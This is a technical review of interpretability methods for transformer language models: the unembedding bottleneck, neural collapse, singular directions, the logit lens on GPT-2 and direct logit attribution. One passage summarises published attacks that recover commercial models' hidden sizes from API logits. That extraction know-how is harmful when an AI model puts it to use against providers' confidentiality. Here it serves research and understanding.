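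In *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) extend the question to several equally likely tokens, such as "mat", "floor" and "couch" after "the cat sat on the". They prove that a hidden size of 2k is enough to represent every even distribution over k tokens. The class vectors must then form a shape in which any k corners share a face, so that a hidden state in a single direction can give all k tokens the same score, higher than any other token's. A hidden size of 4,096 is therefore enough for 2,048 equally likely tokens. This result assumes ideal hidden states. Allowing for small errors, the required size grows in proportion to k times a logarithmic factor.

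### The effect on training

The bottleneck also limits the training signal. The loss has a slope for each of the V logits, and backpropagation compresses those slopes into d numbers by multiplying them by W_Uᵀ. Any part of the slope vector that is perpendicular to all the columns of W_U never reaches the earlier layers. In the toy example, with Paris as the correct token, this lost part is about 70% as long as the whole slope vector.

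In GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3 and other models, Godey and Artzi found that the lost part was 95–99% as long as the whole. They also trained eight models, each with about two billion parameters and the same transformer layers, but with output layers of different rank. The rank-4,096 model reached the rank-32 model's final loss with about one sixteenth as much training text.

A second experiment separated the training problem from the limit on representable distributions. It used an artificial language in which each sequence repeats a single symbol. A transformer can represent this language perfectly with any vocabulary size, yet models with a hidden size of 576 learned it less reliably as the vocabulary grew, and with 131,072 symbols they failed at every learning rate tested. The simple remedies Godey and Artzi tried all slowed training. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes an alternative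 design with a second pathway for both predictions and training signals.

### Inferring the hidden size from the outputs

Because of the rank limit, someone who sees enough complete logit vectors can also work out the model's hidden size. In the toy model, the hidden states (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5) produce logits of (3, 2, 1, −2) and (1, 2, 3, −2). A third state, (1, 1), produces (2, 2, 2, −2), which is the average of the first two. However many outputs an observer collects, only two are linearly independent, which reveals that the hidden size is two.

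Rounding errors give a large matrix of real outputs a higher rank than it should have. An observer therefore counts only its large singular values. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches each of a set of perpendicular directions, and here about d of them are large while the rest are close to zero. This method works only if the observer has more outputs than dimensions and the outputs vary in every dimension.

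Carlini and colleagues applied this principle to commercial models in "Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" (2024). They found hidden sizes of 1,024 and 2,048 for OpenAI's Ada and Babbage models. In "Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information" (2024), Finlayson and colleagues estimated a hidden size of about 4,096 for a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Logits identify the output layer only up to a change of coordinates. For any invertible matrix A,

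W_U · h = (W_U · A⁻¹) · (A · h)

so two models with different class vectors and different hidden states can produce identical logits. An observer can recover the space of possible logit vectors but not the model's own coordinates. Rankings alone may reveal much of that space. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) gives a theorem under which the main singular directions of a matrix of rankings approximately span it. The theorem assumes that the hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution and that the tokens' logits have equal variance and low correlation, conditions that real models need not meet.

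### The contrast with image classifiers

Image classifiers can settle into a much more regular arrangement, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020 as neural collapse. They kept training standard image networks after these had fitted all their training labels, and four patterns emerged in the last layer:

- The hidden states of each class gathered around their average, the class mean.
- The class means, measured from their common centre, approached equal lengths and equal angles to one another, as far apart as possible.
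- The class vectors lined up with the class means.
- The network's choice came to match the class with the nearest mean.

With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two centred means approaches −1/(C − 1). This arrangement needs at least C − 1 dimensions. A ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes and a 2,048-dimensional final hidden state has enough, but a language model with 128,000 tokens and 16,384 dimensions doesn't. The toy example also has one token too many, because at most three vectors can be equally far apart in two dimensions.

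Other conditions don't hold for language models either. Image datasets often have the same number of examples of each class, whereas some tokens are thousands of times more frequent than others. The loss can't fall to zero because many contexts have several acceptable continuations. Language models are also usually trained on the same text only a few times.

Complete collapse would make a language model worse, because the hidden state has to distinguish contexts that share a next token. If every context followed by "the" had the same hidden state, the model would have to predict the same alternatives to "the" in all of them.

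Wu and Papyan tested how far language models move in this direction in "Linguistic Collapse" (2024). They trained small transformers of different sizes on simple synthetic stories and treated the next token as the class of each hidden state. They measured how tightly the states of each class clustered, how evenly the class means spread out, how well these means matched the class vectors, and how often the model chose the class with the nearest mean. Larger models and those trained for longer were generally closer to collapse, and models closer to collapse tended to predict new text better. Some of this relationship remained when size was held constant, but the correlation doesn't show that the geometry caused the better predictions.

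### Reading the unembedding matrix through its singular values

Singular value decomposition offers a way to study the class vectors without running the model. It writes the unembedding matrix as

W_U = sum of σ_i · u_i · v_iᵀ

Each v_i is a direction in the hidden state, u_i lists how a step in that direction affects every token, and the singular value σ_i is the strength of the effect. The v_i are perpendicular to one another, as are the u_i.

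The toy matrix has two such directions.

| Direction in the hidden state | Singular value | Paris | Rome | the | blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.71, 0.71) | 2.83 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| (0.71, −0.71) | 2 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | 0 |

The stronger direction separates blue from the other tokens, and the weaker one separates Paris from "the". *How Does Attention Help?* (2026) finds that about 10 to 30 singular values of GPT-2's token matrix stand out from the rest, which resemble random noise.

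In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) read the token lists for the 30 strongest directions in three open models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B. For each direction, Miyashita calculated the average cosine similarity between the class vectors of the 20 tokens with the highest values in u_i. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

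Many of the lists had a recognisable theme. The strongest direction in GPT-OSS favoured punctuation and common words such as "the" and "and", while others favoured software terms or numbers. Several directions in Gemma favoured English spellings from before the nineteenth century that used the long s. This letter looks like an f, as in "myfelf". The similarity score for these tokens reached 0.88, compared with a maximum of 0.30 for GPT-OSS. Qwen's most tightly clustered lists consisted of Korean characters.

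Miyashita also compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions. Gemma's lists did not change, but Qwen's changed considerably. Some of Qwen's lists contained words he considered unfit to publish, and these appeared in both versions. He concluded that the words came from the original training data and recommended the method as a safety check before release.

The lists are good evidence that some groups of tokens have similar class vectors, but weaker evidence about training data or behaviour. Miyashita attributes prominent clusters to text that was common in training, but he did not examine the training data, and he also reports that tokens absent from training can end up with nearly identical vectors. A cluster could therefore reflect either a lot of training text or very little. It also doesn't show that a model tends to produce those tokens, because that depends on the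 hidden states the model computes.

The method also has three gaps. Miyashita lists the tokens at only one end of each singular direction, but the sign of a direction is arbitrary, so the tokens with the most negative values matter as much as those with the most positive. He doesn't remove the average class vector, which adds the same amount to every logit and has no effect on the probabilities. He also covers only 30 of the 1,536 to 2,880 directions in these models.

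The weakest directions can affect token probabilities more than their singular values suggest. In the toy example, adding (0.5, 0.5) to the hidden state (1.5, 0.5) moves it along the stronger direction and leaves the probabilities of Paris, Rome and "the" almost unchanged. Adding (−0.5, 0.5), a step of the same length along the weaker direction, changes the logits less in total but makes all three tokens equally likely.

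Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, found the same effect in ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models. Xu removed the average class vector, took the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values, and replaced each hidden state's component along these directions with its average over other texts. This moved the logits less than random changes of equal length did, but on average it changed the predictions several times as much. The effect varied widely between texts, and it was larger than that of the random changes in only 47–68% of them, depending on the model.

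Xu explains that a singular value gives every token equal weight, while a prediction depends mostly on a few likely ones. A direction that has little effect on most of the vocabulary can still decide between "cup" and "glass". This qualifies Elhage and colleagues' observation that the unembedding matrix is concentrated in a small fraction of the dimensions, because the remaining dimensions can still matter to the output despite their weak effect on the logits as a whole.

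### Sharing weights between input and output

Weight tying reuses the embedding matrix as W_U. This saves memory, but each vector must then both represent its token in the input and score how strongly a hidden state predicts that token next.

Models with separate input and output matrices learn quite different input and output vectors for each token. *Representational Capacity* (2026) compares these vectors in several such models and finds them largely perpendicular. It also reports that nearly all the models whose token vectors overlapped strongly with one another used shared weights for input and output. Sharing doesn't fully explain the overlap, because a few models with shared weights had little of it and some with separate weights had more.

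Miyashita's comparison is harder to interpret because Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B each use the same matrix for the input embeddings and the output layer, while GPT-OSS-120B uses separate ones. Some of the patterns in the first two models may come from the matrix's role at the input.

Sharing weights also affects what the final classifier returns when applied at the start of a network. If we ignore normalisation and position, a token's own logit is then the dot product of its vector with itself, which is the square of the vector's length. If the toy model shared its weights, the input token Paris would enter as (2, 0) and receive a logit of 4, ahead of 2 for Rome, 0 for "the" and −2 for blue, so the top token would be the input itself. Separate input and output matrices have no such built-in match. GPT-2, on which nostalgebraist first tried the logit lens, shares its weights.

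## The logit lens on GPT-2, 2020 to 2021

Before 2020, most research on transformers' internals studied attention, particularly which earlier positions each layer drew on. *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) instead read the hidden states between the layers.

### Applying the final step to every layer

At one position in the text, let h_l be the hidden state after layer l. The logit lens puts it through the operations that GPT-2 applies after its last layer:

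probabilities at layer l = softmax(W_U · norm(h_l))

At the last layer this gives the model's actual output. At any earlier layer it gives a distribution that the model itself never computes.

nostalgebraist worked mainly with the largest version of GPT-2, which has 1,558 million parameters, 48 layers, hidden states of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A passage of 20 tokens therefore yields 960 distributions, one for each position and layer. The post displays them as a grid, with the text running from left to right and the layers stacked from bottom to top.

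GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its input embeddings and its output layer, so nostalgebraist thought of that matrix as a dictionary between vectors and tokens. It maps input tokens to the network's first vectors, and the last vectors to predictions. Nostalgebraist tested whether it could also translate vectors from the layers in between.

In the toy example, suppose the hidden state at the last position of "The capital of France is" equals (0.5, 1.0) after a middle layer. The table compares this state's readout with the model's output.

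| Token | Logit, middle layer | Probability, middle layer | Logit, last layer | Probability, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 0.18 | 3 | 0.66 |
| Rome | 1.5 | 0.30 | 2 | 0.24 |
| the | 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.09 |
| blue | −1.5 | 0.02 | −2 | 0.004 |

At the middle layer, "the" ranks first. The remaining layers add (1.0, −0.5) to the state, which lifts Paris to the top.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, describe the method in terms of these later additions. The model's real output depends on h_l plus everything that the layers after l add to it:

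output logits = W_U · norm(h_l + sum of later updates)

The logit lens sets that sum to zero, which in the toy example means dropping (1.0, −0.5). The readout is therefore the output of a shortened network that nobody trained, and it can mislead if the later layers always make a large correction before the final step.

### Guesses at different depths

nostalgebraist summarised the distributions in three ways:

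- The top guess is the most probable token at a given layer. In the toy model it is "the" at the middle layer and Paris at the end.
- The rank of the final answer is the place of the model's eventual top token in an earlier layer's list. Paris ranks third at the toy model's middle layer.
- The KL divergence KL(final‖layer) compares the whole distribution at a layer with the final one. It is 0.64 for the toy model's middle layer.

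The rank and the KL divergence both compare a layer with the model's own output, so a layer scores well if it agrees with that output, even when the output is wrong.

The main example was a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The top guesses at early layers were usually wrong but often sensible. They included "000" after "We train GPT-3", and "enormous" and "massive" after "GPT-3, an". After "GPT-3, an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor", as in "autoreceptor", which later layers replaced with the correct ending, "oregressive".

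After "model with 175", the early guess was "million". The layers then converged on a comma, but the text continues with "billion".

nostalgebraist described a general progression from nonsense in the earliest layers, through words of roughly the right type or register, to better guesses, and noted that some of these stages can be missing. Northeastern's *Week 1*, material for a university course on interpretability, gives a similar sequence for "Miles Davis plays the", where the top guess goes from "thing" to "jazz" to "horn" and finally to "trumpet".

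The ranks showed convergence earlier than the top guesses did. At most positions in the GPT-3 passage, the final answer ranked near the top by the middle layers, even where another token still ranked first. nostalgebraist concluded that GPT-2 forms a "pretty good guess" somewhere in the middle and refines it in the later layers.

The post supported this with plots of a few passages rather than averages over many texts. A 2026 blog post by a self-described beginner, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, provides some averages for GPT-2 small, a version with 124 million parameters. Over 60 prompts, the median rank of the final answer stayed between 1 and 43 at all 11 layers tested. The rank of 43 was at the earliest layer, and it looks very good for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

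Much of that apparent success came from a bias toward common tokens. GPT-2's final step adds a fixed amount to each token's logit, whatever the hidden state, and these amounts correlated at 0.66 with the log of token frequency. When the blogger subtracted them, the median rank at the earliest layer went from 43 to 910. The sample is small, but a change this large is a reason for caution about early ranks. If the final answer is "the" or a comma, it can rank high at a layer that has extracted almost nothing from the prompt.

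### Inputs that vanish from the readout

Before GPT-2's first layer, weight tying makes the readout close to the input token. KL(final‖layer) dropped abruptly across the first layer and then declined smoothly. After one layer out of 48, the distribution already looked more like the final output than like the input. nostalgebraist had expected a gradual change, with early layers resembling the input and late layers resembling the output.

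In the post, nostalgebraist first interpreted this as the model discarding its input almost at once. The commenters Gurkenglas and algon33 suggested also measuring each layer against the input, and Gurkenglas pointed out that the original plots were incomplete. nostalgebraist agreed and added the correction that KL divergence is not a distance, so a sharp fall in it does not mean that the model has travelled most of the way along a path.

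Let A, B and C be the distributions (0.5, 0.5), (0.25, 0.75) and (0.1, 0.9) over two tokens. KL(A‖B) is 0.14 and KL(B‖C) is 0.09, but KL(A‖C) is 0.51, more than twice the sum of the other two. KL divergence is therefore not a true distance, since the distance from A to C could never exceed the sum of the distances from A to B and from B to C.

KL(final‖input) is also very large, because the input distribution puts nearly all its probability on one token. Some values were so far above 30 that nostalgebraist capped the colour scale there to keep the rest of the plot readable.

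The new plots showed KL(input‖layer), which is roughly the negative logarithm of the probability that a layer's readout gives to the input token. This divergence still jumped after the first layer, but by much less, and stayed below 30. The input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands, whereas a randomly chosen token would most likely rank beyond ten thousand. How well the readouts preserved a token depended on its context, and the results for three commas in the same passage changed very differently across the layers.

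In the clearest case, GPT-2 had to repeat a rare word. nostalgebraist gave it two sentences about plasma, the second cut off after "Other times, when people say". The model correctly predicted "plasma", but the word ranked poorly in the readout until the last few layers, where it rose to the top. In another test, with repeating text, the upper half of the network picked up the pattern, but the lower half still showed no sign of it after several repetitions.

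The replotted data offered a partial explanation, showing that the layers preserved "plasma" strikingly well at the position where it first occurs. nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve surprising tokens so that they can be copied later, but noted that "G" and "PT" were not well preserved at their first appearance in the GPT-3 passage.

Induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues described later, help to explain how "plasma" could appear so late. These attention components look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. In this example, an induction head at the second "say" would find the first one and copy the word after it. Until then, the hidden state at the second "say" need not contain "plasma", because the word is stored at an earlier position. *Progress Report 4* (2022), a blog post comparing nostalgebraist's plots with another visualisation,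 also mentions induction heads.

BERT, a Google model trained to fill in hidden words, behaved in almost the opposite way. A few months before nostalgebraist's post, Kao, Wu and colleagues (*BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers*, 2020) applied BERT's output layer to its earlier layers. When they fed in complete sentences, the top token usually matched the input, and in most of the models they tested it matched for over 80% of tokens at the intermediate layers. A likely reason for the difference is that BERT is trained to predict the token that belongs at each position, while GPT-2 is trained to predict the next one.

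### Claims and caveats

The post's main finding was that GPT-2's intermediate states often make sense as predictions of the next token. nostalgebraist also speculated that the model mostly "thinks in predictive space", turning inputs into predicted outputs almost immediately and then refining them. The reasoning was that GPT-2 has a fixed number of layers to turn a representation of one token into a prediction of the next, so the longer it keeps something resembling the input, the fewer layers remain for the conversion.

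nostalgebraist chose the word "lens" because the method is only one way to extract information from a hidden state, and expected the states to contain other information that token scores can't show. One commenter proposed a test: train a linear model to recover the input token from each layer. This could reveal whether the input survives in directions that W_U barely registers. nostalgebraist doubted that GPT-2 had many such directions, since squeezing 50,000 tokens into 1,600 dimensions leaves little room to waste, but Elhage and colleagues' later findings on these matrices suggest that there may be more room than that.

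Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) name two further limits in *PatchLens*, an interface that makes the method available to non-experts. Later layers may overwrite the token that ranks first at an early layer, and information the model relies on may never rank first. In one of their examples, the layer-20 readout at the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower ranks France first and Paris third. Copying that hidden state into a prompt about the Colosseum nevertheless changes the model's answer from Rome to Paris. Replacing a hidden state with one from another run is called activation patching, and it tests whether the state affects the output, which the readout alone can't establish.

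### Why middle layers can be decoded

As nostalgebraist pointed out, the lens would fail on a model that computes the same function as GPT-2 but rotates its hidden state between layers, with each layer undoing the previous rotation before using the state. The hidden state would still contain the same information, as in the earlier example with swapped coordinates, but the intermediate vectors would no longer line up with the class vectors.

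In the toy example, rotating the middle state by 180 degrees changes it from (0.5, 1.0) to (−0.5, −1.0). The logits become −1, −1.5, −2 and 1.5, and the lens gives "blue" a probability of 0.86. If the next layer rotates the state back, the model still answers "Paris".

Two features of transformers make such rotations unlikely. One is the residual connection. Because each layer only adds to the existing state, a layer that adds nothing leaves the coordinates unchanged. To make the half turn, a layer would have to add (−1.0, −2.0), a vector twice as long as the state itself. A network can learn to do this, but training doesn't favor it unless the new coordinates lower the loss.

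The other feature is weight decay, a training method that keeps weights small by penalising approximately the sum of their squares. This penalty favours spreading a change over many layers. If a change needs a weight of 1 in a single layer, the penalty is 1. If ten layers each make a tenth of the change with a weight of 0.1, the total penalty is 10 × 0.1², or 0.1. The argument applies best to changes that a network can divide in this way, and copying a word from an earlier position may not be one of them.

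BERT-base and BERT-large both have residual connections and normalisation, yet Kao and colleagues could recover the input much less accurately from BERT-large, especially from its early layers. They concluded that these structures can't guarantee a readable middle layer, but they did not identify the cause of the difference.

Belrose and colleagues found more direct evidence that later layers refine a prediction. They repeated Jastrzębski and colleagues' test of whether each layer's update points against the gradient of the loss, using Pythia 6.9B, which has 32 layers. At every layer, the cosine similarity was negative at least 95% of the time. The similarities never exceeded 0.05 in magnitude, but they were much larger than chance would produce. For random vectors with the same number of dimensions, the 5th percentile was about −0.0006.

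The team also removed Pythia's layers one at a time. Removing the first layer seriously damaged the model, while removing any other single layer barely raised its loss. This fits nostalgebraist's observation of a sudden change at the first layer followed by gradual refinement.

As nostalgebraist acknowledged, the residual and weight-decay arguments explain the gradual part but not the sudden one. A commenter suggested that the first layer makes such a difference because it can draw on hundreds of words of context, while the embedding reflects only one token. nostalgebraist also considered whether a token's vector might also represent whatever usually follows it. If so, "plasma" would survive as "the kind of word that comes after plasma", and the earliest readouts should look like reasonable guesses made without context. Some did, but just as many were odd words such as "Garland".

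### Other models and a changed decoder

In May 2021, nostalgebraist published a second notebook, which applied the lens to models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters. They included CTRL and GPT-Neo, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. The lens worked reasonably well on the different sizes of GPT-2, but Belrose and colleagues report that it failed to extract useful information from GPT-Neo.

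nostalgebraist therefore tried a variant that keeps the model's last layer as part of the decoder:

probabilities at layer l = softmax(W_U · norm(h_l + F_L(h_l)))

Here F_L(h_l) is what the last layer adds when its input is the earlier state h_l. The variant skips only the layers between l and the last one.

Running the last layer before decoding can help when middle states carry a constant offset. Suppose every middle state in the toy model is shifted by (−2, −2), and the last layer adds (2, 2) to undo the shift. The state (0.5, 1.0) then appears as (−1.5, −1.0), and the ordinary lens ranks "blue" first with a logit of 2.5. Running the last layer restores the original state, so "the" ranks first again.

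nostalgebraist reported that the change helped dramatically with some models. Belrose and colleagues judged it only partly successful. In their example with GPT-Neo 2.7B, even this version produced no interpretable predictions before layer 21. They also found that the original lens struggled with BLOOM and one of the OPT models, both released after 2021.

Including the last layer in the decoder makes the readout harder to attribute to one hidden state. The layer's attention can bring in a token from another position, and the layer also receives states unlike those it handled in training. A sensible word in the readout may therefore come partly from the last layer's computation.

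### Choices that alter the readout

Descriptions of the logit lens differ in how they treat the final normalisation. Belrose and colleagues apply all of it, including the learned scale and shift. In the original GPT-2 plots, nostalgebraist took the states after the normalisation but before the scale and shift. Northeastern's course material gives the logits as W_U · x, with no normalisation.

Dividing a state by its size keeps the order of the tokens, but the other parts of the normalisation can change it. If the learned scale doubled the toy model's first coordinate and halved its second, the middle state would go from (0.5, 1.0) to (1.0, 0.5), and Paris would move from third place to first. The learned shift adds a fixed amount to each token's logit, so including it can favour common tokens, as in the GPT-2 small ranks.

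The logit lens also works less well on some older models, including BERT, because they normalise the residual stream itself after every addition.

The state can also be read at different points within a layer. Suppose one layer of the toy model changes the state from (0.5, 1.0) to (1.5, 0.5). Its attention part adds (1.0, 0), and its feed-forward part then adds (0, −0.5). Between the two, the state is (1.5, 1.0), with logits of 3, 2.5, 2 and −2.5, so Paris already ranks first. A readout at the end of the layer also ranks Paris first, but it doesn't show that attention put it there.

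nostalgebraist's 2021 notebook explored the contributions of the two parts. *transformer-utils*, a software library for running the lens on GPT-2 and loading GPT-Neo, can fetch states from any point in a layer. *LogitLens4LLMs* (2025), a toolkit for newer models such as Llama 3.1, captures the outputs of both parts. Those outputs are additions to the stream rather than the running total, so decoding them on their own answers a different question.

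Layer numbers also differ between sources, which matters when comparing results. nostalgebraist numbered the layers from 0 to 47, so layer 0 is the first transformer layer. Kao and colleagues used layer 0 for the embeddings, before any transformer layer has run. In GPT-2, the readout at Kao and colleagues' layer 0 returns the input token, while at nostalgebraist's layer 0 that token has largely disappeared.

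nostalgebraist's first plots coloured each cell of the grid by the top token's logit. This logit tended to rise with depth, but a token's probability also depends on the other tokens' logits. *transformer-utils* can plot probabilities instead.

The prompt affects how easy the readout is to interpret. In a workshop with 13 philosophy students, Lincroft and colleagues found that the lens works best when the expected continuation is a single predictable token. One student gave Llama 3.1 8B a series of pairs such as "king: queen" and "actor: actress" and asked it for a partner for "pilot". Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly, but the final answer was "co", presumably the first piece of "copilot".

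## Scoring single components by the tokens they favour, 2021 to 2026

The logit lens decodes the residual stream, which is a running sum of vectors. The unembedding matrix can therefore also score each vector in the sum, showing which tokens that vector made more or less likely. Researchers first applied this to attention heads and feed-forward weights, and later to the gradients that change the weights during training.

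### Direct logit attribution

The attention part of a layer consists of several heads, which work in parallel with separate weights. Their outputs add up, so apart from constant bias terms the final hidden state is

h_L = embedding + sum of all head outputs + sum of all feed-forward outputs

Without the final normalisation, the logits would split in the same way, and a component that added the vector c would contribute W_U · c. Layer normalisation complicates this because it divides by a standard deviation s, which depends on the whole sum. The usual solution is to take s from the actual run and hold it fixed. The other steps of the normalisation are linear apart from the learned shift, so the logit of token t becomes

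logit of t = constant + sum over components of (w_t · g(c)) / s

Here w_t is the token's class vector, and g subtracts the mean of c's entries and applies the learned scale. The constant comes from the learned shift and any biases. This method is called direct logit attribution.

In the toy example, suppose the last layer again starts from the middle state (0.5, 1.0), but this time attention adds (0.4, −0.1) and the feed-forward part adds (0.6, −0.4).

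| Source | Vector | Paris | Rome | the | blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State before the layer | (0.5, 1.0) | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | −1.5 |
| Attention | (0.4, −0.1) | +0.8 | +0.3 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Feed-forward | (0.6, −0.4) | +1.2 | +0.2 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Final state | (1.5, 0.5) | 3 | 2 | 1 | −2 |

Researchers often measure how much each component contributes to the difference between two tokens' logits, instead of to a single logit. For example, the logit for "The" starts 1 higher than the logit for "Paris". Attention closes that gap, and the feed-forward part then puts the logit for "Paris" 2 higher.

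Attribution with the normalisation held fixed measures a component's contribution to the run that took place, which can differ from the effect of removing the component. RMSNorm without its learned scale would divide the final state by 1.12, so attention would contribute 0.72 to the logit of Paris. If attention added nothing and the feed-forward output stayed the same, the final state would be (1.1, 0.6) and RMSNorm would divide it by 0.89. The logit of Paris would then be only 0.20 lower.

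### Feed-forward layers as lists of tokens

A feed-forward layer's output is itself a sum of many smaller vectors. The layer has two weight matrices with a nonlinear function f between them. The first matrix holds one "key" vector k_i for each neuron, and the second holds one "value" vector v_i. For an input x,

feed-forward output = sum of m_i · v_i, where m_i = f(x · k_i)

The value vectors are fixed after training, and the input determines only their coefficients m_i. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) multiplied each value vector by the unembedding matrix and sorted the scores to get a ranked list of tokens for every neuron. Ignoring normalisation, adding m_i · v_i to the hidden state multiplies token t's probability by e^(m_i · w_t · v_i), before softmax rescales the probabilities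 to sum to one.

The toy layer's feed-forward output, (0.6, −0.4), could be the sum of 0.5 × (1, −1) and 0.1 × (1, 1). The first value vector gives Paris the highest score, 2, and "the" the lowest, −2. The second gives Paris, Rome and "the" the same score of 2, so it leaves the ratios between their probabilities unchanged and lowers only the probability of "blue".

Geva and colleagues tested whether such lists are meaningful in GPT-2 and WikiLM. The GPT-2 model had 12 layers and about 36,000 value vectors. WikiLM, trained on Wikipedia articles, had 16 layers, about 65,000 value vectors and a vocabulary of whole words. They drew ten value vectors at random from each layer and gave the top 30 tokens of each to graduate students in language processing. The students looked for patterns shared by at least four tokens, described them, and classified them as semantic, such as mammals, or syntactic,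 such as past-tense verbs. For WikiLM, they could also classify patterns as names, which make up much of its vocabulary.

In GPT-2, 37% of the listed tokens fitted a pattern, compared with 16% for random vectors with the same mean and standard deviation. In WikiLM, the figures were 55% and 23%, and the only patterns in its random vectors were names. One GPT-2 list included "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "sushi", and another consisted of relative pronouns such as "which" and "whose". Patterns appeared in all layers of both models.

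The lists from whole feed-forward outputs were harder to interpret. After the team excluded patterns made up of punctuation and very common words, only 12% of the tokens in GPT-2's lists and 20% in WikiLM's fitted a remaining pattern. Adding many value vectors together apparently hides their individual themes.

The gap between real and random vectors is large, but a list counts as having a pattern if as few as four of its 30 tokens are related, and most of the tokens on GPT-2's lists fitted no pattern. Geva and colleagues argue that their figures are too low, because the annotators saw the tokens without context and many of the tokens were rare words or fragments. They also checked whether the lists depended on skipping the normalisation. When they applied it, the top 30 tokens had an average overlap of 64.5% with the original list, or about 23 or 24 shared tokens.

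The next experiment examined how tokens reach first place. In 2,000 sentences, the team looked for feed-forward updates that moved the model's eventual answer into first place for good, and for updates that displaced the leading token. For each update, they took the ten value vectors with the largest weighted length and measured how much these changed the relevant token's logit. In a 24-layer GPT-2, the average change was 1.3 for tokens that rose to first place and 0.1 for tokens that lost it, so the displaced tokens seem to have lost their place mainly because others rose. However, these are changes in raw logits, and an update can raise every token's logit by the same amount without promoting any of them. The second toy value vector comes close to doing this.

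Geva and colleagues also used the lists to change the model's behaviour. They picked ten value vectors with words such as "safe", "peace" and "thank" near the top, and fixed their coefficients at 3. On 1,225 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. Perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3, so the model predicted ordinary text less well. Ten vectors that an automatic scorer had rated non-toxic reduced the share only to 52.7%. The manual selection took less than five minutes. Because it used only the token lists, its success is good evidence that the lists indicate what the vectors do.

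### Reading weights without an input

Value vectors feed directly into the residual stream, which makes it natural to compare them with class vectors. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended the method to the weights that read from the stream. They scored each feed-forward key against the token vectors to find the words that would activate it. For an attention head, they combined the two matrices that determine what it copies into a single matrix M, and scored pairs of tokens:

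score(s → t) = w_t · M · w_s

A high score means that when the head attends to token s, it raises the logit of token t. If M swapped the two coordinates in the toy model, it would turn Paris, (2, 0), into (0, 2). The pair from Paris to "the" would score 4, and the pair from Paris to Paris would score 0. A similar product, using the matrices that determine where a head attends, scores how strongly one token attends to another.

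GPT-2's vocabulary gives about 2.5 billion token pairs for each attention head. Dar and colleagues read the 50 top-scoring pairs for some of the 384 heads in GPT-2 medium and found heads that linked parts of words, gendered terms, place names or words on one topic. They selected these heads by hand, so the examples don't show how common such heads are. In about 5% of the key-value pairs in the feed-forward layers, the key and value shared at least 15 of their top 100 tokens, often on themes such as months or organs.

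They also retrained the top three layers of a smaller GPT-2 to judge film reviews and decoded the changes in its weights into words, including "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence". Such words appeared for the feed-forward keys and the attention weights that read from the stream, but not for the value vectors or the matrices that produce the heads' outputs. This is surprising because the value vectors and output matrices add directly to the stream.

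Dar and colleagues tested the translation of weights into token scores without relying on people to interpret words. They compared two BERT models trained from different random starting points. When they compared the raw weights, layers of the two models matched almost at random. After they translated both sets of weights into token scores, most layers matched the layer with the same number in the other model. The models use different internal coordinates but share a vocabulary, which makes the translated weights comparable.

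The method leaves out normalisation and position, and treats each hidden state as a mixture of token vectors. Dar and colleagues justify omitting layer normalisation by saying it changes a vector's length but not its direction. This is only approximately true, because the learned scale can also change the direction. GPT-2 shares its input and output matrices, but in a model with separate matrices, a reading could depend on which one is used.

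### Heads that raise and lower the right answer

Token scores for a head's weights show what it could contribute in general, while direct logit attribution shows what it contributed on a particular prompt. The best-known test case is indirect object identification, in which GPT-2 small completes a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the model gets about 80% of such prompts right. Researchers can measure a head's contribution by how much it changes the logit of "Mary" relative to that of "John".

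In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced the behaviour to 26 heads, which they sorted into seven classes. "Name mover" heads attend to Mary's name and copy it to the last position, which raises the logit of "Mary". "Negative name movers" also attend to the name but lower its logit. A correct answer can therefore be the net result of heads with opposing effects. In some counting tasks, late components push the right answer out of first place.

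A single head can also help on some prompts and hurt on others. *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) studied how GPT-2 small predicts the third letter of an acronym. Three heads, including head 10 in layer 10, were mostly responsible for the prediction. The study then generated examples that the model got wrong, most often where the correct letter was A or S. Attributing the logits to individual heads showed that head 10 in layer 10 was also the main source of these errors.

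### Direct effects, erasure and compensation

Direct logit attribution measures only the path from a component's output to the final step, ignoring any effect the component has on later layers. In the task with John and Mary, "S-inhibition" heads help suppress "John" by changing where the name movers attend. Much of the S-inhibition heads' influence therefore appears in the name movers' scores instead of their own.

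A component's direct score can also be misleading if a later component removes its output. The contributions still add up to the correct logits, but a large positive one and a large negative one may nearly cancel. Suppose the toy attention part adds (0.4, −0.1), and a later component adds (−0.36, 0.09), removing 90% of it. Attribution gives the first component +0.8 for Paris and the second −0.72, although their combined effect is 0.08.

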